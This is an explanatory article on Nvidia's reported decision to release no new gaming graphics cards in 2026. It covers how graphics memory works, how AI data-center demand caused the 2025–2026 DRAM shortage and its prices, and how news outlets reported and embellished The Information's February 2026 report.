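# Nvidia's 2026 pause in new gaming graphics cards and the AI memory shortage

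## Gaming graphics cards, their memory and Nvidia's release pattern before 2026

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that draw the images in computer games and also run artificial intelligence models. Its gaming GPUs are sold under the brand name GeForce. For about a decade it has released a new GeForce generation roughly every two years, usually with some revised cards in between. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia reportedly won't release any new RTX graphics cards this year* (2026), the technology news outlet The Information reported in February 2026 that Nvidia would release no new gaming card that year because memory chips were scarce. The report cited two unnamed people. A memory shortage can delay a graphics card because each model needs a fixed number of memory chips, and the cards buyers expected next differed from the old ones mainly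 in having more memory.

### The parts of a graphics card and their makers

A graphics card is a circuit board that plugs into a slot in a desktop PC. It carries the GPU, the memory that the GPU uses, power circuits and a cooler. The PC's central processor (CPU) runs the game, keeping track of the rules and the position of every object, and sends the card a description of each scene. The GPU turns that description into a picture, dozens of times a second, by doing many small calculations at once. The GPU on the GeForce RTX 5080, a high-end card from 2025, has 10,752 arithmetic units and 45.6 billion transistors on 378 square millimeters of silicon, according to Nvidia's technical paper on the design.

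Nvidia designs the GPUs for its graphics cards but owns no chip factory. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung as the foundries, or contract chip factories, that produce its silicon wafers. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Samsung made the GPUs for the RTX 30 series, and TSMC makes those for the current GeForce generation, the RTX 50 series, on a process Nvidia calls 4N.

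Most finished cards come from board partners, companies that buy GPUs from Nvidia, build the cards and sell them under their own names. When Nvidia (2025) announced the RTX 50 series, it named eleven board partners, including Asus, Gigabyte, MSI and Zotac. Nvidia also sells a few models itself as "Founders Editions". PC Gamer mentions reports from late 2025 that Nvidia planned to stop bundling memory with the GPUs it sells to board partners. If those reports were right, Nvidia had until then supplied the memory with the chip, so Nvidia, rather than its board partners, had to find enough of it.

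The RTX 50 series uses a family of chip designs called Blackwell, after the mathematician David Blackwell. Nvidia also uses Blackwell for its AI accelerators, the processors it sells to data centers to train and run AI models.

### What VRAM does in a game

The memory on a graphics card is called VRAM (video random-access memory). Nvidia's specification tables still label it "frame buffer", after its oldest use, holding the finished picture until the monitor displays it. This takes little memory, about 33MB for a 4K picture (3,840 by 2,160 pixels) at four bytes a pixel.

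The material the GPU uses to make the picture takes up far more of the space. Textures, the images of brick, skin or bark that a game wraps around its three-dimensional shapes, usually take a large share. A single texture of 4,096 by 4,096 points fills 67MB at four bytes a point, twice as much as the finished picture. Games compress their textures but keep a great many of them ready. VRAM also holds the shapes themselves and, in games with ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light rays, a searchable index of where those shapes lie. Nvidia says new compression in its RTX 50 GPUs shrinks this data by several hundred megabytes in very detailed scenes.

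When a game needs more VRAM than the card has, the overflow goes into the PC's main memory, and the GPU must fetch it through the card's slot. The game may then stutter or fall back on blurrier textures. An RTX 5080 can read its VRAM at 960GB a second, fast enough to read all 16GB once per frame at 60 frames a second, while a stick of ordinary PC memory delivers between 32GB and 70GB a second. If a game already fits in the card's VRAM, adding more has almost no effect on performance. Two cards with the same GPU but different amounts of memory can therefore perform alike in one game and very differently in another.

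AI models that run on a home PC also need VRAM, sometimes more than games do. Nvidia gives the example of FLUX.dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, which needs over 23GB in the 16-bit number format most developers use to publish their models. Among desktop cards in the two latest GeForce generations, the RTX 40 and RTX 50 series, only the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 have that much. A 4-bit version of the model fits in less than 10GB.

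### GDDR7, HBM and DDR5

VRAM is a form of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory of nearly all computers. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. Manufacturers package those cells differently for different processors, and three kinds of DRAM matter for the events of 2026.

Most RTX 50 cards use GDDR7 memory, as do some professional and data-center cards. It comes as separate flat chips that sit around the GPU on the circuit board. Each chip, which the trade calls a memory module, holds 2GB or 3GB. GDDR7 is fast because it sends signals very quickly over a fairly small number of wires. On RTX 50 cards, each data line carries 28 or 30 gigabits a second. The signal uses three voltage levels and carries 1.5 bits per cycle. The older GDDR6X used four levels and carried 2 bits per cycle, but three levels are easier to tell apart amid electrical noise, so GDDR7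 can run at a higher rate.

AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack DRAM chips, join them with vertical connections, and supply the stack for mounting beside the processor in the same package. The short distance allows a far wider connection than a GDDR7 module has, so a stack can move more data even though each wire runs more slowly. This packaging is difficult, and Nvidia relies on a technique called CoWoS to do it, which places the processor and memory side by side on a common base.

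DDR5 is the main memory of recent PCs and servers. It serves the CPU, and in a desktop PC it comes on removable sticks that fit into motherboard slots, some distance from the processor. An owner who runs short of DDR5 can buy another stick, but getting more VRAM means replacing the graphics card, so a card's capacity at purchase matters more. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which PC Gamer calls the big three of DRAM, make all three kinds of memory.

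### How the memory bus fixes a card's VRAM

Nvidia cannot give a card any amount of VRAM it likes. The GPU reaches its memory through a set of data lines called the memory bus, and it has one controller for every 32 of those lines. Each controller normally serves one module. Two short sums therefore give the capacity:

- number of modules = bus width in bits ÷ 32
- VRAM = number of modules × capacity of one module

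The RTX 5080 has a 256-bit bus. Each memory module uses 32 bits of the bus, so the card has eight modules, and at 2GB each they make 16GB. The RTX 5070 has a 192-bit bus, so it has six modules and 12GB. The RTX 5090 has a 512-bit bus, with sixteen modules and 32GB.

The bus also sets the speed of the memory. On the RTX 5080, each of the 256 lines carries 30 gigabits a second, for a total of 7,680 gigabits a second. There are eight bits in a byte, so this equals the 960GB a second mentioned above.

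Widening the bus to add memory would require more memory controllers, which are part of the GPU, so Nvidia would have to use a different chip. The larger chips use much more silicon. The RTX 5090's GPU has a bus twice as wide as the RTX 5080's and, at some 750 square millimeters, about twice the area, though most of the extra area is used for things other than the bus.

A card can have more memory than its bus width normally allows. The RTX 5060 Ti has a 128-bit bus, which normally allows four modules and 8GB, but Nvidia also sells a 16GB version. A post on the forum of the hardware site TechPowerUp describes the likely method, a "clamshell" layout with modules on both sides of the board. This doubles the capacity without changing the bandwidth, but it also requires twice as many modules, which is a drawback when they are in short supply.

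The remaining option is to use modules that hold more. Memory makers quote capacity in gigabits, eight to the gigabyte, and the 16-gigabit (2GB) chip had long been standard in graphics cards. In 2025, Sims reported in TechSpot's *SK hynix confirms 3GB GDDR7 modules* that SK Hynix planned a 24-gigabit (3GB) version. Samsung had introduced one in late 2024, and Micron had put one on its product roadmap. With 3GB modules, a 192-bit card goes from 12GB to 18GB and a 256-bit card from 16GB to 24GB. The market research firm TrendForce similarly described the benefit as 50% more memory without redesigning the bus, though each module reportedly cost at least three times as much as the old one.

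Nvidia had already used the larger modules in its RTX 5090 for laptops, which went on sale in March 2025 and is a different product from the desktop card of the same name. The laptop version has eight memory modules on a 256-bit bus, totalling 24GB, so each module must hold 3GB.

### The GeForce release pattern

Nvidia numbers its GeForce generations in steps of ten. Within a generation, a higher number means a faster and more expensive card, and the suffix "Ti" marks a step up from the plain model. A "Super" card is a later revision that keeps the generation's GPU architecture but has more of the chip's units enabled, more memory, a lower price or some combination of these.

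| Generation | First cards on sale | Refresh |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 20 | September 20, 2018 | Super cards from July 9, 2019 |
| RTX 30 | September 17, 2020 | No desktop Super cards; added Ti models in 2021 and 2022 |
| RTX 40 | October 12, 2022 | Super cards from January 17, 2024 |
| RTX 50 | January 30, 2025 | None by the end of 2025 |

The gaps between generations were 24, 25 and a little over 27 months. TweakTown's *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (2026) describes the two-year release cycle as a decade old, but the gaps were already lengthening somewhat before memory ran short. Three of the four generations went on sale in September or October, which made some commercial sense. Nvidia says in its annual report that desktop gaming products typically bring in more revenue in the second half of its fiscal year, roughly August to January.

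Nvidia's Super refreshes were less regular. Only two of the three generations before the RTX 50 series had one. The first Super cards came less than ten months after their generation launched, and the second came after fifteen months. The same intervals would put an RTX 50 Super launch between mid-November 2025 and early May 2026.

### The RTX 50 line and the refresh that buyers expected

Nvidia announced the first four RTX 50 cards on January 6, 2025 at CES, the annual consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas. The RTX 5090 and 5080 went on sale on January 30 and the RTX 5070 Ti on February 20. The RTX 5070, which Nvidia had promised for February, arrived on March 5. Cheaper models followed between April and July. The desktop line at the end of 2025 was as follows, excluding an RTX 5090 variant for the Chinese market.

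| Model | Memory bus | VRAM | US launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 | 128-bit | 8GB | $249 |
| RTX 5060 | 128-bit | 8GB | $299 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 128-bit | 8GB or 16GB | $379 or $429 |
| RTX 5070 | 192-bit | 12GB | $549 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 256-bit | 16GB | $749 |
| RTX 5080 | 256-bit | 16GB | $999 |
| RTX 5090 | 512-bit | 32GB | $1,999 |

All of these cards use GDDR7 memory except the RTX 5050, which uses the older GDDR6. The prices are the ones Nvidia suggested, but shops often charged much more for the three most expensive models in the first months after launch.

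No RTX 50 desktop card has more than 16GB but less than 32GB of memory, so a buyer who wanted slightly more than 16GB in a new one had to go from a $999 card to a $1,999 card. Reviewers had also complained that capacities had stopped growing. Nvidia's comparison tables support this for some models. Capacity rose from 10GB on the RTX 3080 to 16GB on the RTX 4080, and from 8GB on the RTX 3070 to 12GB on the RTX 4070, but the RTX 5080 and RTX 5070 have the same amounts as the RTX 40 cards they followed. Sims wrote that every RTX 50 card except the RTX 5090 had the same VRAM as its predecessor, which is slightly too strong, since the original RTX 4070 Ti had 12GB and the RTX 5070 Ti has 16GB.

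Sims thought 12GB or 16GB might be enough for now, but worried more about the next few years, especially if new game consoles came with more memory. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in gaming GPUs, sold its 16GB Radeon RX 9070 at a list price close to that of the 12GB RTX 5070, and Sims attributed the AMD card's lead in certain games to its larger memory.

Leaks during 2025 described Super cards that would address most of these complaints. In *GeForce RTX 5080 Super And 5070 Super May Arrive*, HotHardware's Lilly relayed a post from the hardware forum Chiphell about an RTX 5070 Super with 18GB, which would mean six 3GB modules. Lilly also connected the rumored 24GB RTX 5080 Super with repeated teasers from the board partner MSI for a 24GB RTX 5080. Sims added a 24GB RTX 5070 Ti Super to these rumors. An anonymous forum post is weak evidence by itself, but 3GB modules on the existing buses would produce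 the capacities it gave, so the cards were at least easy to build if the modules were available.

Sims considered an RTX 50 Super debut in late 2025 or early 2026 plausible, based on earlier Super refreshes. CES in January 2026 was a natural occasion for an announcement because Nvidia had presented the RTX 40 Super cards at the show in 2024 and the RTX 50 series there in 2025. Nvidia itself had not announced an RTX 50 Super card.

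Almost the only reason to buy an RTX 50 Super was its 3GB memory modules, since buyers had little reason to expect much more speed. According to the rumors Sims collected, only the RTX 5070 Super would gain arithmetic units, and only a few hundred. PC Gamer's reviewers had found that the existing cards already ran reliably above their rated clock speeds, and the magazine doubted that a refresh with higher clocks alone would sell well.

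## How AI demand made memory scarce in 2025 and 2026

The 3GB modules that an RTX 50 Super card would need come from the same three companies that supply AI data centers. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung took 37.8% of the world's DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, or 87% in total, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). From the second half of 2025, all three favored the cloud companies that run AI data centers, which left other buyers with few alternative suppliers.

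### What the data centers bought

AI accelerators need HBM, but cloud companies also began to buy ordinary server memory in bulk. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), which also draws on TrendForce, links this to AI's spread from training models to inference, or running them for users. Cloud companies added general-purpose servers as well as AI servers, and ordered RDIMMs, the server version of DDR5 memory sticks, in many capacities instead of mainly the largest.

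AI agents added to the demand in 2026. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running programs and looking things up, and the CPU does much of this work. DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), from TrendForce's price-tracking service, describes ordinary servers with RDIMMs as the main memory platform for agents. A shortage of server CPUs had held back some purchases. As the shortage eased, cloud companies and server makers ordered still more memory, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

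In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put memory at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, counting both DRAM and NAND flash, the storage memory in solid-state drives. It forecast 68% for 2027, with total capital spending up another 50%. That would mean memory spending more than doubling while spending on everything else fell by about 9%, which seems unlikely during a building boom. In November, TrendForce lowered its forecast of 2027 DRAM revenue to about $1.15 trillion, still 69% above 2026, according to Kwon's *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망* (2026).

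### Why HBM takes more silicon per gigabyte

Memory makers produce DRAM on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they cut into chips. A factory can process only so many wafers a month, so its output depends on how many bits it gets from each one. Micron's Manish Bhatia said in June 2026 that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that the ratio rises with each HBM generation.

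Part of the difference comes from the design of the chips. The vertical connections in an HBM stack run through the silicon and take up space that could hold memory cells, and the very wide data connection needs extra circuitry. Faults during stacking also contribute. A stack may contain twelve chips, and one bad chip or bond can ruin the whole stack. If each chip had a 98% chance of being added without a fault, only about 78% of twelve-chip stacks would work. Taller stacks are more likely to fail, which is probably one reason the ratio keeps rising.

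As an example, suppose a maker moves 10,000 wafers a month from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and each wafer would have given 1,000 working chips of 2GB. (The number of chips is a round figure chosen for the sum.) At a ratio of exactly three:

- ordinary DRAM lost = 10,000 × 1,000 × 2GB = 20 million GB a month
- HBM gained = 20 million GB ÷ 3 = about 6.7 million GB a month
- net loss of DRAM of all kinds = about 13.3 million GB a month

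The lost 20 million GB could have supplied 1.25 million PCs with 16GB each. A different number of chips per wafer would change these totals, but making each gigabyte of HBM would still mean giving up at least three gigabytes of ordinary memory.

Makers accepted that exchange because HBM sold for much more. HBM3e, the generation in use in 2025, had cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. If it used three times as many wafers, each HBM3e wafer brought in roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times as much money as a DDR5 wafer. TrendForce expected the price gap to narrow by the end of 2026, with HBM3e costing one to two times as much as DDR5. At those prices a DDR5 wafer would bring in more, even before counting the cost of stacking HBM3e.

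Prices in late 2026 suggest that this has happened. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip sold for about $52 in October, or $3.25 a gigabit, according to East Money's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026). TrendForce put the 2027 price of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, at $3 to $5.50 a gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). GDDR7 therefore competes with server DDR5 as well as HBM for production lines, so a drop in HBM orders would not necessarily free any wafers for graphics cards.

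### What was left for PCs and graphics cards

According to DRAMeXchange, memory makers kept to the volumes they had promised PC manufacturers for 2026 but had less to offer beyond that because they moved capacity to server memory. Cailianshe's *10月DRAM价格再创新高* (2026) reported that TrendForce expects the South Korean makers' output of PC DRAM to fall by more than 20% in 2027.

Smaller Taiwanese suppliers have picked up some of the business. Nanya's DRAM revenue rose 59.9% in the third quarter of 2026, and Winbond's rose 48.9%. But these two and a third company, PSMC, together had only about 3% of the market, and they concentrate on older manufacturing processes. They can supply memory for televisions and network equipment but are of little help to a company that needs GDDR7.

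GDDR7 became scarce even though demand for it was initially lower than expected. In July, TrendForce reported that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a professional card, had generated fewer GDDR7 orders than expected, and that weak laptop sales had reduced demand further. Prices rose anyway because memory makers had switched capacity to other products. This is fairly strong evidence that the shortage began because of how makers allocated their production lines, not because demand for graphics memory surged.

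By October demand had picked up as well. *記憶體漲價潮再起* (Su, 2026) relayed TrendForce's finding that AI chips were now driving GDDR7 orders, while output was limited because memory makers preferred to use their advanced lines for server DRAM. Some PC brands were considering a return to the older GDDR6 to save money, just as suppliers were winding down its production. Nvidia also had limited memory to allocate and reportedly put AI accelerators first (TrendForce, *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans No New Gaming GPU in 2026 Amid Memory Tightness*, 2026).

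### DRAM prices from mid-2025 to November 2026

DRAM makers and their large customers negotiate contract prices for bulk deliveries every month or quarter. Distributors and traders sell small lots for immediate delivery at spot prices. The spot market is much smaller but reacts faster, so spot prices often change direction first.

The rise surprised professional forecasters. In September 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) still anticipated a price decline in the first half of 2026, though a narrower one than before. By late October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) had raised the forecast for fourth-quarter growth in contract prices of conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) from 8–13% to 18–23%. The actual increase was 45–50%.

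Average memory prices in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded the most extreme case that analysts had modeled, according to TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026). Han (2026) reported in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* that contract prices rose sharply again in the second quarter, and that by June the shortage had spread from HBM and other premium products to almost every kind of memory. TrendForce put the industry's revenue at $53.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, about $155 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $192.6 billion in the third.

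Very little of that growth came from selling more memory. Counterpoint, another research firm, calculated that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026). The average price per unit must therefore have risen to about 4.5 times its year-earlier level.

The increases then slowed. TrendForce forecast rises of 13–18% for the third quarter and 10–15% for the fourth. The table gives recent prices for two common chips. The contract prices come from Cailianshe, East Money and a second East Money article, *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌* (2026), and the spot prices come from Kwon.

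| Chip | Contract price in 2026 | Spot price, November 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DDR4, 8 gigabits (1GB) | $26 in September, $27.50 in October, $28 in November | $42.71 |
| DDR5, 16 gigabits (2GB) | $50 in September, $52 in October | $60.33 |

The contract price for DDR4 reached a record in November, but it rose only 1.8% from October, compared with a one-month jump of 50% in July 2025. The price of DDR5 has more than doubled since the end of 2025, and in October it set a record for the tenth month in a row. At October's price, the eight chips in a 16GB set of DDR5 cost $416, nearly as much as the $429 launch price of a complete RTX 5060 Ti with 16GB. That card uses GDDR7, which is sold under separate contracts, so the $416 figure doesn't apply to its memory. TrendForce reported that graphics memory prices were rising in both the third and fourth quarters, but gave no percentage for GDDR7.

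DDR4 prices are an imperfect measure of the overall shortage. DDR4 is an older type of memory that the big makers are abandoning, and it now costs slightly more per gigabyte than DDR5. Part of its price increase would probably have happened without AI.

Spot prices have started to fall. In mid-November, sellers were cutting prices to clear stock while buyers waited for further declines, according to Seo (2026) in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세*. On November 27, the spot prices of both chips in the table fell by less than 1%, and both chips still cost more on the spot market than under contract.

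### Production cuts, stockpiling and long contracts

AI demand explains most of the shortage, but memory makers made it worse by restraining output. At the end of 2025 they held little stock and strictly controlled output, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* of December 31, 2025. DRAMeXchange also lists "disciplined production cuts" among the reasons for higher prices of consumer DRAM, the memory in products such as televisions and set-top boxes. It notes that Taiwanese makers could not add enough DDR4 capacity to compensate. Since total shipments still grew slightly, makers cut output of particular products, not of DRAM overall.

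Stockpiling also contributed to the shortage. The market had favored buyers until the third quarter of 2025, when AI server installations exceeded expectations and the large cloud companies began adding to their DDR5 stocks and planning purchases for 2026 and 2027. Evertiq reported in October 2026 that PC makers were buying aggressively too, despite weak laptop sales, because they expected supplies to be tight in 2027. Such orders make a shortage look larger than current use would justify, and they can disappear quickly if buyers decide they have enough.

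It is hard to say how much of the demand is of this kind. TrendForce's December bulletin described stocks at cloud companies and leading PC and phone brands as steady, while smaller buyers were running out. Many of the large orders are also binding. According to S&P Global's note of June 30, 2026, Micron's customers have committed $22 billion, about $18 billion of it in cash deposits, under "take-or-pay" contracts, which oblige a customer to pay whether or not it takes the goods. A company is unlikely to put down that much for precautionary duplicate orders.

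Long contracts, however, shift the shortage onto buyers without them. Several US cloud companies have signed multi-year agreements that limit how far suppliers can raise prices (DRAMeXchange, *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases*, 2026). By December 2026, price ceilings covered nearly half of the volume purchased. Han reported in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (2026) that further agreements were set to worsen the imbalance in 2027.

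In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported a more alarming estimate from industry sources, who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two or three quarters. TrendForce, by contrast, expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as makers expand capacity and adopt more advanced processes. Both could be right if the sources meant the memory left for buyers without long contracts, but a 30% to 50% drop is not credible as a forecast of total output.

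### Why new supply is slow and when the makers expect relief

A memory plant takes years to build and equip, so deciding to build one during a shortage adds little to supply until much later. Samsung cited this delay in predicting that the shortage would last. Even with more wafers, memory makers would need more capacity to package and test chips, and Evertiq reported that limits on both were already restricting the supply of server memory in late 2026.

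The industry's history also gives makers reason to be careful. Fortune (2026) describes a cycle in which high prices lead memory makers to overinvest, the new plants flood the market and prices collapse. Makers may therefore prefer to expand late. The take-or-pay contracts reduce the risk of expanding, since customers now bear some of the cost if demand falls. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) of July 22 noted that all three makers were adding capacity and bringing new plants online.

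Micron has repeatedly pushed back the date when it expects the shortage to ease. In December 2025 it expected tight conditions to last beyond calendar 2026, according to the transcript *MU Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. In June 2026 it expected them to last beyond 2027. In November chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said supply would be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and that Micron had already sold 75% of its 2027 supply. Samsung said in October that it expected the shortage to continue through 2028. SK Hynix said the same month that its DRAM and HBM output was effectively sold out through 2029, though this included contracts still under negotiation. Signed agreements covered a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

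The makers benefit when customers believe memory will stay scarce, because worried customers sign long contracts. Outside forecasters expect the pressure to ease somewhat sooner, but few predict cheap memory. TrendForce forecasts that conventional DRAM prices will rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. Together, these increases would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around mid-2027. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects the 2027 DRAM shortage to be the worst in more than 15 years, with average annual prices falling only in 2028, when new plants begin to deliver in volume.

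Some recent news suggests that memory prices could ease earlier. Customers resisted price increases of 15–20% in fourth-quarter negotiations, which delayed large deals. The contract price of a common type of NAND flash fell 8% in November, its first monthly decline in 23 months. Chinese cloud companies have also cut some orders for server DRAM, although North American companies bought the chips instead. Even if DRAM prices level off in 2027, makers of graphics cards may see little improvement, because their memory will still compete with server memory for the same production lines.

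## The decision of December 2025 and the report of February 2026

Rumors that the memory shortage would delay the RTX 50 Super cards circulated three months before The Information's report. On November 7, 2025, an X account called Uniko's Hardware claimed that 3GB GDDR7 modules had become too scarce for consumer desktop cards and that Nvidia had cancelled the Super series as a result. Tom's Hardware (2025) relayed the post and suggested that Nvidia might save its 3GB modules for more profitable products such as the RTX PRO 6000.

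Others soon contradicted this, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA told AIB partners it has NOT canceled RTX 50 SUPER plans* (2025). MEGAsizeGPU, another leaker on X, wrote that Nvidia had moved the cards from the first quarter of 2026 to the third. The Hong Kong site HKEPC reported that Nvidia had told its board partners the same thing. Benchlife, a Taiwanese site, reported that no board partner had received any design information by November, and called all talk of cancelling or postponing the cards nonsense. HKEPC's report and Benchlife's claim about design information could both be true, since Nvidia could give its partners a rough date long before it gave them a design.

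In December, a post on the Chinese forum Board Channels claimed that Nvidia would supply 30–40% fewer of its existing gaming GPUs in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, PC Gamer reported. Fudzilla's *Nvidia plans deep cuts to GeForce output as memory dries up* (2025) offered two possible explanations. Nvidia might be unable to buy enough memory, or it might expect weaker demand because higher memory prices were making PCs more expensive.

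### CES 2026 and the January statements

Nvidia announced no new GeForce card at CES in January 2026. On January 5, hours before an online presentation for gamers, its GeForce account posted on X that "No new GPUs will be announced", according to TechSpot (2026). The FPS Review noted that Nvidia had unveiled GPUs at the show in each of the previous five years. This time it presented DLSS 4.5, a new version of the AI software that lets a GeForce card draw a game at a lower resolution and then enlarge the picture. NVIDIA (2026) also promised RTX 50 owners a new mode, due in the spring, that can add up to five AI-generated frames for every frame the card draws in the usual way.

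Also in January, MEGAsizeGPU posted that Nvidia would release no new gaming GPU in 2026 and had already cut supplies to board partners by 15–20%, according to TechRadar (2026). The post came from a single anonymous account, some weeks before The Information's report made the same main claim.

At CES, an Asus representative gave the media the impression that the RTX 5070 Ti had reached the end of its production life, and the review channel Hardware Unboxed reported it. Asus then withdrew the remark, saying that the representative had given incomplete information and that memory shortages had temporarily affected output. On January 15, Nvidia told Tom's Guide in a short statement that it was still shipping every GeForce model (*'Demand for GeForce RTX GPUs is strong'*, 2026).

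The next day Mujtaba, in *RTX 50 Series Supply Crisis Explained*, gave a more favorable account of Nvidia's conduct for the hardware site Wccftech. An unnamed industry source told Mujtaba that Nvidia had waited longer than most companies before passing on higher memory costs, and was still not passing on all of them. NewMaxx (2026) shared a headline on Reddit that day about Nvidia absorbing the costs "for now" to protect gamers. The source's remarks, however, imply that buyers were already paying part of the increase. Mujtaba also relied on people close to Nvidia and its board partners, who had reason to present the company favorably, and gave no figure for the share of the costs that Nvidia was bearing.

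Mujtaba's source also denied that Nvidia had stopped supplying memory with its GPUs. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA has reportedly cut GeForce RTX GPU supply by up to 20%*, MEGAsizeGPU said the same, citing board partners. But Tom's Hardware later reported that Nvidia had stopped doing so in late 2025, so the accounts still conflict.

### What The Information reported on February 5

On February 5, 2026, The Information published *Nvidia to Delay New Gaming Chip Due to Memory Chip Shortage*, by Wayne Ma and Qianer Liu. Most of the article is behind a paywall, and several other outlets based their coverage on passages posted on Reddit. Overclock3D's *Nvidia delays next-gen RTX 60 series GPUs to 2028, report claims* and Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60 reportedly delayed until 2028* quote those passages at length.

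Ma and Liu wrote that Nvidia had finished designing an incremental update to the RTX 50 line, code-named "Kicker", and had scheduled it for 2026. In December 2025, Nvidia managers decided to delay Kicker and told employees and suppliers, without giving a new date. The managers mentioned the worldwide memory shortage, which had raised prices, and the need to prioritize memory for AI chips.

The claims in the article do not all have the same support:

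| Claim | Source given | Date or amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia will release no new gaming GPU in 2026 | Two people with direct knowledge | The whole year |
| Nvidia finished the Kicker design | The same two people | None |
| Managers delayed Kicker in December 2025, partly because of memory | The same two people | No new release date |
| Nvidia is cutting production of RTX 50 GPUs | One of the two | No amount |
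| RTX 60 mass production was due to begin at the end of 2027 | One of the two | No new date |
| 2026 would be the first such year in three decades | None | – |

The claims about 2026 are therefore better supported than those about production and the RTX 60 series, each of which depends on one person. Ma and Liu attributed the original date for the RTX 60 series to that person but gave no separate source for the delay.

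The managers reportedly called the memory shortage "one reason" for the delay, but many later headlines presented it as the only one. HotHardware's *NVIDIA May Push Back Launch Of RTX 50 Super* (2026) suggested, as its own speculation, that Nvidia was also under little pressure to release anything faster because AMD had no card to challenge its top models.

MEGAsizeGPU's January post gives the report some support, though perhaps less than it seems to. If managers told suppliers about the delay in December, a leaker with contacts at board partners could easily have heard of it by January, and the leaker and The Information may have been passing on the same message. Their agreement would then be evidence that Nvidia sent the message, but not that it had settled its plans for the rest of 2026. *Nvidia’s RTX 50-series Super refresh is delayed* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that Ma and Liu allowed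 that Nvidia could bring its schedule forward again.

It is also unclear whether the December decision kept the cards out of CES. Bonifield treated the two as connected. But if HKEPC was right in November, Nvidia had already moved the launch to the third quarter of 2026, and an announcement in January was unlikely anyway. In that case, the managers' December decision left an already delayed launch without a date.

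Ma and Liu also wrote that universities, startups and the technology units of state-owned companies in China have come to depend on Nvidia's newest gaming GPUs for AI work, because US export controls keep its most advanced AI chips out of the country. TrendForce noted in its summary of the article that a year without a new gaming GPU would affect these buyers too.

### "RTX 60 in 2028" and "RTX 50 Super cancelled"

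Other outlets repeated the report within hours, and some added details, most commonly a date for the next generation. heise's *Nvidia Graphics Cards* (2026) credited The Information with reporting that the RTX 60 series had been postponed to 2028, and Overclock3D and Club386 put 2028 in their headlines. Ma and Liu had given only the old date for mass production, the end of 2027. TechRadar's *Nvidia might not have any new gaming GPUs in 2026* (2026) presented 2028 as a presumption and noted that the report did not specify it. HotHardware also noted that the report gave no length for the delay.

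The inference is reasonable for the start of production, because any real delay from the end of 2027 leads into 2028. But cards reach shops some time after mass production begins, so a 2028 launch was likely even under the old plan. Club386 thought the original schedule pointed to a launch at CES in January 2028. heise allowed more time, estimating that production starting in early 2028 would bring cards to market from the summer. With the same gap of about six months, production from the end of 2027 would also have meant cards in mid-2028. "Delayed to 2028" therefore makes the delay sound more definite than it was, and possibly too short. If Nvidia moved production back by a year, the cards might not arrive until 2029. Bonifield's wording, 2028 "or even later", fits the evidence better.

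Tom's Hardware's *Report claims Nvidia will not be releasing any new RTX gaming GPUs* (2026) also mentions a rumor at CES of an RTX 60 launch in the second half of 2027, which is hard to reconcile with mass production starting only at the end of that year. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia won't release new gaming GPU for 'first year in three decades'* (2026) mistakenly gives the end of 2027 as the new production date, when it was the old one.

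The second common addition was that Nvidia had cancelled the RTX 50 Super. KitGuru's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60 debut might be delayed* reported that the shift of memory to AI products had apparently led to a cancellation, and heise used the same word in its summary. Ma and Liu had reported only a delay, with no new date. A company can keep a finished design and release it when memory becomes cheaper, and later reports described the Super cards as ready but on hold. The cancellation story went back to the Uniko's Hardware post in November, before Ma and Liu's article, and may have influenced how some writers interpreted the new report.

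The name "RTX 50 Super" is itself a small inference. The Information used the code name Kicker, which was new to HotHardware, and other outlets matched it to the rumored Super cards. The match is very likely correct, because Ma and Liu wrote that Nvidia's in-between updates typically bring more memory and processing power, and the Super cards were the only RTX 50 refresh that the leaks had described in any detail. But the report does not confirm the 18GB and 24GB capacities in many articles about Kicker, which come from the 2025 leaks. It also gives no figure for the production cut; figures such as 20% and 40% come from MEGAsizeGPU and Board Channels.

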